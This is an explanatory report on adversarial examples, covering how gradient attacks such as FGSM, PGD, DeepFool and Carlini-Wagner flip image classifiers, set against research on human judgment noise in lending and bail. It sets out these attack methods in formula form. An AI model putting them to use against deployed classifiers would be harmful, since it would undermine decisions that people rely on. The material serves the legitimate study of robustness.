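# Adversarial fragility of neural networks and the claim that models decide more consistently than people

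## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean to decide consistently?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make the model's answer wrong. Most of the well-known ones are images with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice, which turn the model's correct label into a wrong one. The alteration can also be physical. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) opens with driving systems that read a Stop sign as a speed limit sign after someone has added a little graffiti. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the first known instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple arithmetic units whose settings are learned from examples.

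Lenders also use machine-learning models to decide who gets a loan, and a standard argument for using them is that they decide more consistently than people do. Adversarial examples seem to weaken that argument, because the model gives different answers to two inputs that a person can hardly tell apart. How much they weaken it depends on what "consistently" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

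### From an input to a decision

A classifier is a model that takes an input as a list of numbers and assigns it to one of several categories. For example, a picture from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny colour photographs, is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value). The classifier uses these numbers to calculate a score for each category, then chooses the category with the highest score.

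For a yes-or-no decision a single score and a cut-off are enough. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, a study of how computer arithmetic affects fairness audits, write the rule in this form:

f(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the application, s(x) is its score and t is the cut-off. For home-purchase loans in California, Zhang and Chu set each model's cut-off so that the model would approve the same share of training applications as the lenders had. For three models, the cut-offs were between 0.76 and 0.83.

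Suppose a bank decides on loans using a model with only two inputs, the applicant's income and the amount requested, both in thousands of dollars. The model multiplies the income by 0.04 and subtracts 0.10 times the amount requested. It then puts the result, z, through the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The cut-off for approval is 0.75. Ana states an income of $50,000 and asks for $9,000. Her z is 1.1 and her score is 0.7503, so the bank approves the loan. If she had stated an income of $49,900, her score would have been 0.7495 and the bank would have refused.

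The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer changes from one category to another. For a score with a cut-off, it consists of the inputs that score exactly the cut-off. At Ana's bank it is a straight line on a chart of income against loan size. For a $9,000 loan, the line crosses at an income of about $49,965, which is $35 below Ana's. In an image classifier the boundary is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the same principle applies. Zhang and Chu explain that a decision can flip only if something moves the score by at least its distance from the cut-off, |s − t|. This condition holds whether the change comes from a lie about income, a rounding error or a new version of the model.

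### How small is small?

A perturbation is a change made to an input before it reaches the model. Write it as δ, so that the model receives x + δ in place of x. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a test allows, and this needs a measure of size. Researchers mostly use two:

largest change to any one entry: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δⱼ|

Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

The two measures allow different kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the most common budget for the largest change is 8/255. All 3,072 entries may change, but none by more than about 3% of its range. If every entry changes by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 forbids that, but it lets an attacker change a single entry by half its range if the others stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026),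 a work on the theory of deep learning, acknowledges that neither measure is a perfect model of human perception. They are useful because they make explicit what the attacker may do.

Once the budget is set, an adversarial example can be defined exactly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) defines it as any input that the classifier gets wrong within the budget's distance of an input it gets right. *SDM* (2026), which presents a tool for testing robustness, uses a formula that doesn't require the original input to be classified correctly, so an input that the model already misclassifies is, strictly, its own adversarial example. This apparent slip does no harm in scoring a model, because an input that the model gets wrong even when unaltered should not count as robust.

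Two scores follow. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For n test inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, and with 1(…) standing for 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false:

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1( f(xᵢ) = yᵢ )

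robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) Σ 1( f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

Robust accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy but never higher, because a change of zero is within every budget. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. For every test picture the network classified correctly, the attack found a nearly identical one that it misclassified.

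Testing cannot establish robustness "for every δ", because nobody can try all the perturbations within a budget. Salvatore and colleagues explain that testers instead run a set of strong attacks and count an input as robust if all of them fail. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which better attacks can only lower. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) accordingly uses "robust" only for the measured result and claims no guarantee. It also reports accuracy at a series of budgets, because a model may resist attacks at a small budget and fail badly at a large one, so a robust accuracy means very little without its budget. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of published robust models, the best model under the Euclidean budget of 0.5 reaches 87.28% robust accuracy and 95.51% clean accuracy, and the paper links the high robust accuracy to the weakness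 of that budget.

All of this assumes a correct answer to compare with. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but for a loan the correct answer is whether the applicant would repay. Nobody knows that when the decision is made, and the bank never learns it for the people it refuses. Loan studies can instead measure the flip rate, which is the share of cases whose decision changes under a stated kind of change to the input, regardless of whether the new decision is better or worse.

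### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal settings and training data, and can calculate which way to push each entry. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the outputs, which may be a label alone or a label with a confidence score. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its settings. Black-box attacks are harder to carry out, but NIST reports that deep networks are still vulnerable to them.

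White-box tests mainly establish the worst case. They show whether a damaging change exists within the budget, not how often applicants will find it. Ana presumably learns only whether she got the loan, and she cannot submit ten thousand trial applications. Someone who works for the bank, or for the firm that sold it the model, may have much closer to white-box access.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

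Ana's file illustrates all four. The decision has *repeatability* if the bank runs the same file through the same model on Monday and again on Thursday and approves it both times. There is *agreement between deciders* if two loan officers, or the models of two banks, reach the same decision on her file. *Local stability* means giving the same decision to cases that differ only in ways that should not matter. If Ana forgot $100 of interest and stated an income of $49,900, a bank with local stability would still approve her, but her bank would not. The decision has *retraining stability* if her original file is still approved after the bank retrains its model in January on another year of repayments.

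Social scientists have long drawn similar distinctions, asking whether a test gives the same result on another occasion or with another examiner. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) draw on this work in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They write that a model that makes very different predictions for similar inputs may lack "internal consistency". They also repeat an old warning that a measure can be reliable without measuring the right thing, though a highly unreliable one cannot be valid. A bank could, for example, wrongly turn Ana down every time it assessed the same application.

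Agreement between deciders and retraining stability are easy to confuse when the deciders are models, because both compare two models' decisions on the same file. The difference is whether the two models are used side by side or one replaces the other. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, describes predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person. If two such models differ on Ana, two banks that each use one will disagree about her, and a bank that replaces one with the other will reverse its own decision. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that choosing one model over another means denying loans to some people who would otherwise have had them, and that chance differences in the data the lender collected are enough to cause this.

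Accuracy figures do not measure retraining stability. *Wisdom of the Ensemble* (2020), which calls this stability simply "consistency", notes that successive trainings can yield models with the same accuracy whose predictions overlap to different degrees. Other authors measure how much the predictions change and call it "churn", as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes. *Technical Note*, an early paper on the stability of learning algorithms, describes engineers who were disturbed when fresh data from an unchanged industrial process produced a radically different set of decision rules.

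Repeatability and local stability are even more clearly separate in a frozen model. Once the bank has frozen its model, the model is a fixed function, which assigns exactly one output to each input. It is therefore repeatable, however bad its rule is. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose stated income in whole dollars is an even number. Ana would get the same answer every time she applied, but the opposite answer if she stated an income one dollar higher. The definition of a function doesn't require similar inputs to have similar outputs. The network that Salvatore and colleagues tested is a realistic example. As a fixed function, it gives each picture the same label every time, but it has no local stability at the tested budget around the pictures it classifies correctly.

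"By construction" needs a qualification, because computers evaluate the function in rounded arithmetic, and the rounding varies with the chip and the software. Zhang and Chu kept a language model of 4 billion parameters fixed, along with its cut-offs and 204,204 records, and varied only the arithmetic. Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the decisions on three chips. A faster and coarser setting flipped 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, or about one in 5,000, and only 38% of the records that flipped on either chip flipped on both. A bank could avoid these differences between set-ups by using only one. But a repeat run of a larger model in a common serving configuration also changed 4 decisions, and on an AMD chip running 8-bit arithmetic, a record's decision depended on which other records were in the same batch. Identical weights and inputs are therefore not quite enough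 to guarantee the same decisions, though very few changed in these repeat runs and none changed under strict arithmetic.

### The human side of the comparison

For people, the corresponding term is noise. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define it as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. The variation can be between people, as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses, or within one person, as when the same doctor decides differently in the afternoon. This report uses the term judgment noise to distinguish it from random changes to an input. In an article also called "Noise", Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a case close to Ana's, in which a customer accidentally sent the same application file to two offices of a financial firm and got very different quotes.

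*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains the book's finer divisions of noise using the example of judges passing sentence. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Stable pattern noise arises because a particular judge is harsher on particular kinds of crime. Occasion noise comes from the judge's mood or the weather on the day. In this report's terms, occasion noise is a failure of repeatability, while level noise and stable pattern noise are failures of agreement between deciders. None of the three concerns local stability, because the case itself stays the same in each.

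At a 2018 conference, Kahneman said of algorithms, "You present them the same problem twice, and you get the same output", and added that this is not true of people (Relihan, *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*). The law review's author answers that a model trained on noisy human judgments can learn the noise too, and Higham sees adversarial attacks as exposing instabilities in deep learning itself.

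## Why are models said to decide more consistently than people?

Sunstein (2022) makes a blunter version of Kahneman's remark about presenting the same problem twice. He writes in *Governing by Algorithm?* that "Algorithms eliminate noise", and that to this extent they prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. Two bodies of evidence support the claim. Simple formulas have predicted more accurately than experts since the 1950s, and experts who judge the same case disagree far more than their employers expect. The first finding is about accuracy, but it bears on consistency because psychologists came to attribute the formulas' advantage to the experts' inconsistency.

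### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, a trained person forms a judgment from the information. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the information, usually as a weighted sum. The studies he reviewed favoured the formulas. Twenty-five years later, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) found no study in which clinical judgment had predicted better than a formula when both used the same codable information. Meehl had accepted one exception in 1965, but the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed it. *Robophobia*, a law article by Woods about people's distrust of machines, cites large meta-analyses that have since upheld Meehl's claim.

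Restricting the comparison to "the same codable information" leaves out whatever an expert notices that is not on the form. Within that restriction, Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' codings did predict survival.

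The formula can work without well-chosen weights. At the University of Oregon, Dawes put graduate students' test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their colleges on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated 0.48 with the ratings that the faculty later gave the students, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be useless. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19, although Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison.

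An expert could do worse than a formula like this by making the same mistake every time, so the result alone is not evidence that experts are inconsistent. Goldberg connected the result to consistency.

### A formula that imitates a judge

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then used this formula in place of the psychologist.

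By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than the formulas built to imitate them. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical formula's scores correlated 0.31. The advantage is small, but it remained when Goldberg built the formulas on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

His explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and illness change the clinician's ratings of the same profile, while the formula applies the clinician's usual policy every time. He also worked out when the imitation should win, starting from an established equation for a judge's accuracy:

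accuracy of the judge = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the formula = G·Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the scores of those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between what each of them leaves unexplained, and it is positive if the judge picks up real patterns that no weighted sum can express. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the formula's advantage:

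advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08, which makes the first term about 0.07 and the second about 0.05. The psychologists' departures from their own formulas contained some real insight, but the insight added less accuracy than the departures took away.

Inconsistency may not explain all of those departures. A psychologist may habitually read two scores in combination, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of the same data, found that several nonlinear formulas fitted the clinicians better than the linear one did. Goldberg's own paper has better evidence that formulas do better by removing random variation. He averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, which cancels much of that variation. The averaged judge scored 0.35,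 higher than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to the averaged judge brought no further improvement, scoring only 0.33. Averaging also cancels lasting differences between psychologists, so the result can't separate one person's inconsistency from disagreement among the 29.

### The exception was lending

Dawes knew of one published study in which formulas did worse than the people they imitated. Libby (1976) gave 43 loan officers, 16 from small Illinois banks and 27 from large Philadelphia banks, five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and the formulas that imitated them classified 72% correctly. Most of the officers (77%) did better than their own formulas.

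Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. He rescaled them, refitted the formulas to the same judgments, and found that 72% of the formulas now beat their officers. So the result depended on how the five ratios were scaled. In Libby's version, the average gap between officer and formula was about one firm in 60. This is weak evidence for either side, and a bank that wants to know whether its loan officers are consistent would do better to measure their consistency directly.

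### How a noise audit works

The direct method is a noise audit. An organisation gives identical files to several of its professionals, who judge them separately. For each pair of people, the auditor divides the difference between their two figures by the average of the two, and then averages the results over all pairs:

noise score = average over pairs of |a − b| / ((a + b)/2)

Suppose one loan officer would charge Ana 8% interest and another 12%. The rates are 4 points apart and their average is 10%, so the noise score is 40%. If a third officer would charge 10%, the two new pairs score 22% and 18%, and the score for all three officers falls to 27%, the average of the three pairs. The bank can calculate this score without knowing what rate Ana should have paid, so it doesn't have to wait years to see whether she repays.

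In a 2016 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Kahneman and colleagues reported audits of ten types of decision at two financial services firms. They scored each type by how much employees' judgments of the same case differed. Scores for six types at the first firm ranged from 34% to 62% and averaged 48%, while scores for four types at the second ranged from 46% to 70% and averaged 60%. Experienced staff seemed to be no more consistent than the rest. An audit of an insurance company gave similar results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations*. The median difference was 55% between underwriters who priced identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters who valued identical claims. Executives expect much less variation. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that when Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who wrote *Noise*,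 asked 828 senior executives how much expert judgments vary, the median answer was 10%.

These gaps are in amounts of money, so they can't be converted into the share of applicants who would get a different yes or no. They are also gaps between different people, so they measure agreement between deciders. Evidence on repeatability compares a person's judgments of the same case on two occasions. Kahneman and colleagues cite pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, with a correlation of only about 0.6 between their first and second ratings. When programmers estimated the same project twice, their two estimates differed by a median of 71%.

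*Noise* uses sentencing as its leading example and ranks the sources of variation in it. As *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* summarises the ranking, pattern noise is larger than level noise, and most of the pattern noise is stable. Lasting differences between judges therefore account for more of the variation than changes in any one judge's mood. If that ranking is right, a court that adopted a single model would become more consistent mainly because the same model would be used for every defendant, and less because its decisions would not vary with mood.

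A noise audit uses identical files, so it cannot detect a decider that treats nearly identical files differently. A bank that approved applicants only when their income was an even number would score zero for noise.

As a remedy, Kahneman and colleagues propose what they call a reasoned rule, with loan applications as their example. The lender picks six to eight relevant variables, such as assets, revenues and liabilities. It expresses each as a standard score, which is the distance from last year's average in standard deviations. It then averages the scores, with liabilities counting negatively, and ranks the applicants. It might refuse the bottom 30%. Any two employees who apply the rule to Ana's file will get the same answer. But the lender updates the averages from time to time, and an applicant near the 30% line can then go from approved to refused even though their file hasn't changed.

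### Bail in New York

The best-known modern test of the claim uses bail decisions. Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) trained a machine-learning model on New York cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court or commit a crime if released. They asked what would have happened if the judges had followed its predictions.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, explains two of the difficulties in making such comparisons. A judge may jail someone for reasons other than the risk, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Kleinberg and co-authors reduced the first problem by choosing decisions in which the law allowed judges to consider little besides risk. For the second, they relied on the courts' random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency. Defendants whom lenient judges released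 could then stand in for similar defendants whom strict judges jailed.

In the simulation, following the model cut crime (mostly failures to appear) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of risk, not just the next most dangerous. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reports that the strictest judges could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing only 48.2% as many people.

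The same essay attributes the model's success to its being less biased than the judges and "not at all noisy". These are separate advantages, but the headline figures combine them. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people charged with minor offenses. Removing this systematic error makes decisions more accurate but not more consistent.

A less famous result from the study better isolates the effect of noise. Kleinberg and co-authors also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and it too did better at reducing crime than the judges. This repeats Goldberg's finding with a far more flexible algorithm. Because the model learned only from the judges' decisions, it presumably learned their habit of overweighting the current charge. Its advantage must then come largely from leaving out the variation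 within and between judges.

Other studies in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review are less favourable to algorithms. One found that a risk score widely used to help judges with bail decisions misclassified more defendants than the judges did, even though it gives identical defendants identical scores. Another identified a group of judges who outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made good use of facts it didn't have.

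### Bail in Harris County

If judges already behaved like formulas, a model would have less inconsistency to remove. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for such formulas in 22,361 misdemeanor bail cases from Harris County, Texas. Twenty-one magistrates had decided whether to release each defendant on a personal bond, a promise to return to court that requires no money in advance. The magistrates granted these bonds in 17.5% of cases.

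The researchers fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's decisions. These are flowcharts with at most five questions in a row about matters such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, one tree matched at least 85% of the decisions, so by that measure most of the magistrates behave like simple algorithms.

The 85% is somewhat inflated because the researchers first removed about 18% of the cases, those that none of the good trees for that magistrate could predict. Before the removal, the accuracy of the best trees ranged from about 60% to 99%. The researchers had reason to remove these cases, since every one of the 100 whose records they read involved an error on a form or a fact missing from the data, such as a charge in another county or the severity of an assault. A magistrate who sets a higher bail for a worse assault isn't being inconsistent, even if the data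 don't record the severity. Still, the fitted trees describe the magistrates only on the cases that trees could predict.

Manchanda and colleagues then matched similar cases and compared the outcomes, which agreed 76% of the time when the same magistrate had decided both cases and about 55% of the time when different magistrates had. They call the second figure close to random guessing, but that benchmark is doubtful. Two magistrates who each granted bond at random in 17.5% of cases would agree about 71% of the time, because both would usually refuse. It is more useful to compare the two percentages with each other, and the gap between them is wide. The trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger.

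So the magistrates differ from one another much more than they differ from themselves, which fits the ranking in *Noise*. The county could therefore get most of the available consistency without any advanced AI, by having everyone follow one magistrate's flowchart, though the researchers do not recommend replacing judges. Someone would have to choose both the magistrate and the flowchart, because the search found 1,188 different flowcharts that described a single magistrate's decisions about equally well.

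The study also shows that the usual comparison is uneven. Its appendix gives the standard argument for algorithms, that they will score two identical cases the same way. No two magistrates had decided the same case, so the researchers had to compare their decisions on similar ones. That is a harder test, closer to one of local stability, and nobody tested an algorithm this way. A flowchart with a branch for defendants over 24 could also give different answers in two very similar cases.

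### Can a model learn the noise?

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* warns that a model can learn the noise. This is part of its broader criticism that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat machine learning as if it were ordinary programming, in which a person writes the rules. If a court trained a model on sentences from its harshest judges, the model would apply their harshness to every defendant.

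The law review concedes that one may still call such a model noiseless, since it reproduces its quirks faithfully. But then, it argues, the model has reduced noise by increasing statistical bias, while the book treats the two as independent sources of error. The usual arithmetic is:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the right interest rate for Ana is 10%. The officers who say 8% and 12% have no bias as a group, and their mean squared error is 4. A model that always outputs 13% has no noise, but its mean squared error is 9.

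Another objection is to the word "unwanted" in the book's definition of noise. If a lenient judge and an average judge differ, someone has to decide which one is noisy, and a developer who picks the training data makes that decision for everyone.

Goldberg's result is the best reply to the worry about learning noise. His formulas learned from noisy ratings and still did better than the people who gave them, because 11 weights fitted to hundreds of cases can't reproduce the random errors in each rating. The bail model that imitated judges suggests that the same can be true of more flexible algorithms if they don't fit their examples too closely. As for the harsh court, the law review itself notes that a uniform practice may be easier to challenge legally than many individuals' separate decisions. Woods adds that a model should be compared with the current method, not with perfection. In Ana's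 case that comparison favours the two officers, so it has to include the size of the bias as well as the absence of noise.

The reply is right about repeatability, and about agreement where one model replaces many deciders. It does not extend to banks that use different models, or to a bank that retrains its own. Its evidence on local stability comes mostly from formulas with a handful of inputs. If one of the 11 questionnaire scores rises by a point, the output of Goldberg's formula changes by exactly the weight on that score, which anyone can look up. In a deep network, the effect of one input depends on all the others, so nobody can tell from a single weight how far the output will move.

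## How does a tiny change to an image flip a network's answer?

Anyone who has a deep network's weights can calculate how each pixel value of a particular image affects the output. Training uses the same kind of calculation. A computer works out how the error on an example would change if each weight rose slightly, then adjusts every weight a little to lower the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, does the calculation for the pixels, and adjusts them to raise the error.

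The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures the error of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. It is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, has one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The well-known attacks all use a gradient of this kind and differ mainly in how they use it.

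### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the closest image to x that a network f would label as l, a wrong answer of their own choosing:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that f(x + δ) = l and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Here δ is the change to the image, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

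c·‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, l)

The loss now measures error against the wrong label l, so lowering it pushes the network towards that label. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalizes changes to the image. A high c keeps the search close to the original, so it may never flip the label, while a low c flips the label with a larger change than necessary. The search therefore tries several values of c to find the closest image that flips the label.

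For every image they tried, on every network, Szegedy and colleagues found a small change that altered the network's label. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to give nearly identical pictures the same label. They made AlexNet, a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, label a range of pictures as ostriches. The typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 levels a pixel value can take.

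They also tested small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits stored as images of 784 grey pixels. One network misclassified 1.54% of the unaltered test digits, but all of them after changes averaging 0.065 per pixel. Random noise almost five times as large caused errors on only 4.3%. Simple linear classifiers with no hidden layers were vulnerable too, so depth could not be the whole cause.

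### One step along the gradient

The search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each positive number in the gradient into +1 and each negative number into −1. The attack therefore changes every pixel value by the full budget ε, raising it if that would increase the loss and lowering it otherwise. It ignores the size of each number in the gradient because the budget limits only the largest change to any one pixel value, so changing the less important pixels by a smaller amount would not help the attacker.

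The method raised a simple linear classifier's error rate on MNIST to 99.9% with a budget of 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that the same one-step attack cut an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at a budget of 0.3.

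Some of these changes were easy to see. On MNIST, each pixel could change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. Their CIFAR-10 limit is hard to compare with the now common 8/255 because they had rescaled the pixel values. They also show an ImageNet photograph whose label flips after a change too small to see, equal to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

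These error rates are history, but *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still reports almost no robustness in an undefended network in 2026.

### Why many tiny changes add up

For a linear score, the one-step attack is exact, and a short calculation explains why it works. Let the score be a weighted sum of n inputs:

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding δ to the input changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. No δⱼ may be larger than ε in size, so no term in this sum can be larger than ε|wⱼ|. A term reaches that limit when δⱼ = ε·sign(wⱼ). The attacker can set each entry separately, so all the terms can reach their limits at once:

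largest shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

To push the score down instead of up, the attacker reverses every sign.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose every weight is 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. With a budget of 1/255, each pixel value can move by at most one of its 256 levels, which shifts the score by about 0.000004. If all these changes push the score towards the cut-off, they shift it by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59, enough to flip the label of an image that had cleared the cut-off by 0.5. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel out. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the largest shift with the same weights and budget is about 0.012.

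Ana's refusal had a different cause. Her bank's model has only two inputs, so small changes to them can't add up to much, and the decision flipped because her score was barely above the cut-off. An image classifier can change its answer even when its scores for the original image were nowhere near borderline.

Goodfellow and colleagues write the largest shift as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), this view implies that all linear classifiers should have adversarial examples and that the problem should get worse as the number of inputs grows. The second implication holds only if the weights don't shrink at the same time. If someone doubles an image's resolution by replacing each pixel with four copies, and gives each copy a quarter of the original pixel's weight, there are four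 times as many inputs but the image's score and the largest shift stay the same. A classifier is fragile when the sum of its absolute weights is large compared with its margins, and having many inputs makes that easier but doesn't guarantee it.

### Taking many small steps

A deep network's score is not linear, so its gradient changes as the image changes. A direction that looked best at the start may be a poor one halfway to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues use this form:

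xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which replaces any pixel value outside the budget with the nearest allowed value.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If changes to other pixels mean that darkening this one now raises the loss, the next step takes it back to 106. Mądry and colleagues used this budget and step size on CIFAR-10, with 20 steps in their hardest test. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. They started each attack from a random point inside the budget.

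PGD only climbs, so it can get stuck on a low peak of the loss and miss a higher one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many places that were far apart, but the loss at those places was nearly the same. The researchers conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better, though they admit that such searches could miss isolated higher peaks. PGD has therefore become a reasonable standard test.

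### Looking for the smallest flip

PGD starts with a budget and looks for a flip inside it. An attacker can also do the reverse and ask how far away the nearest flip is. For a linear score s with its boundary at zero, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the answer as a formula:

δ = −( s(x) / ‖w‖₂² ) · w

This change takes the shortest route to the boundary, and its length is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Ana's z of 1.1 is 0.0014 above the value at which her bank refuses. With the bank's weights of 0.04 for income and −0.10 for the loan request, the shortest route is to lower her income by about $5 and raise her request by about $12. That change has a Euclidean length of about $13, compared with $35 if only her income changes.

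DeepFool applies the same formula to a network by treating the network as linear at each step. It calculates the gradient at the current image, moves the image to where a linear score with that gradient would reach the boundary, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two categories, it estimates the distance to each rival category and moves the image toward the nearest. In one of the paper's examples, the label changes from whale to turtle.

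On two ImageNet networks, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.27% and 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length. The one-step gradient sign method needed changes about 13 and 25 times as long to flip 90% of the images. Part of that gap comes from using Euclidean length as the measure, because the gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full amount, which adds more length than necessary. DeepFool does not always find the smallest change that flips the answer, so even smaller ones may exist.

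Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the original approach of choosing the wrong answer in advance, and searched much harder. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Z stands for the network's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities, and t is the label that the attacker wants. The difference inside g is the highest score among the other labels minus t's score, so it is negative once t scores highest. With κ set to zero, the search stops trying to increase t's relative score as soon as t ties with the highest-scoring other label. A larger κ makes it continue until t leads by that amount, which gives the flip some margin. As before, c balances the size of the change against success. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c in their comparison of methods, with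 10,000 gradient steps for each.

They chose this g by testing seven versions. The worst was the loss that earlier attacks had mostly used, so some of the apparent robustness in earlier tests may have come from a poor search. A stored image can hold only whole-number pixel levels, and rounding to them can undo a very small change, so they adjusted individual pixels afterwards where necessary.

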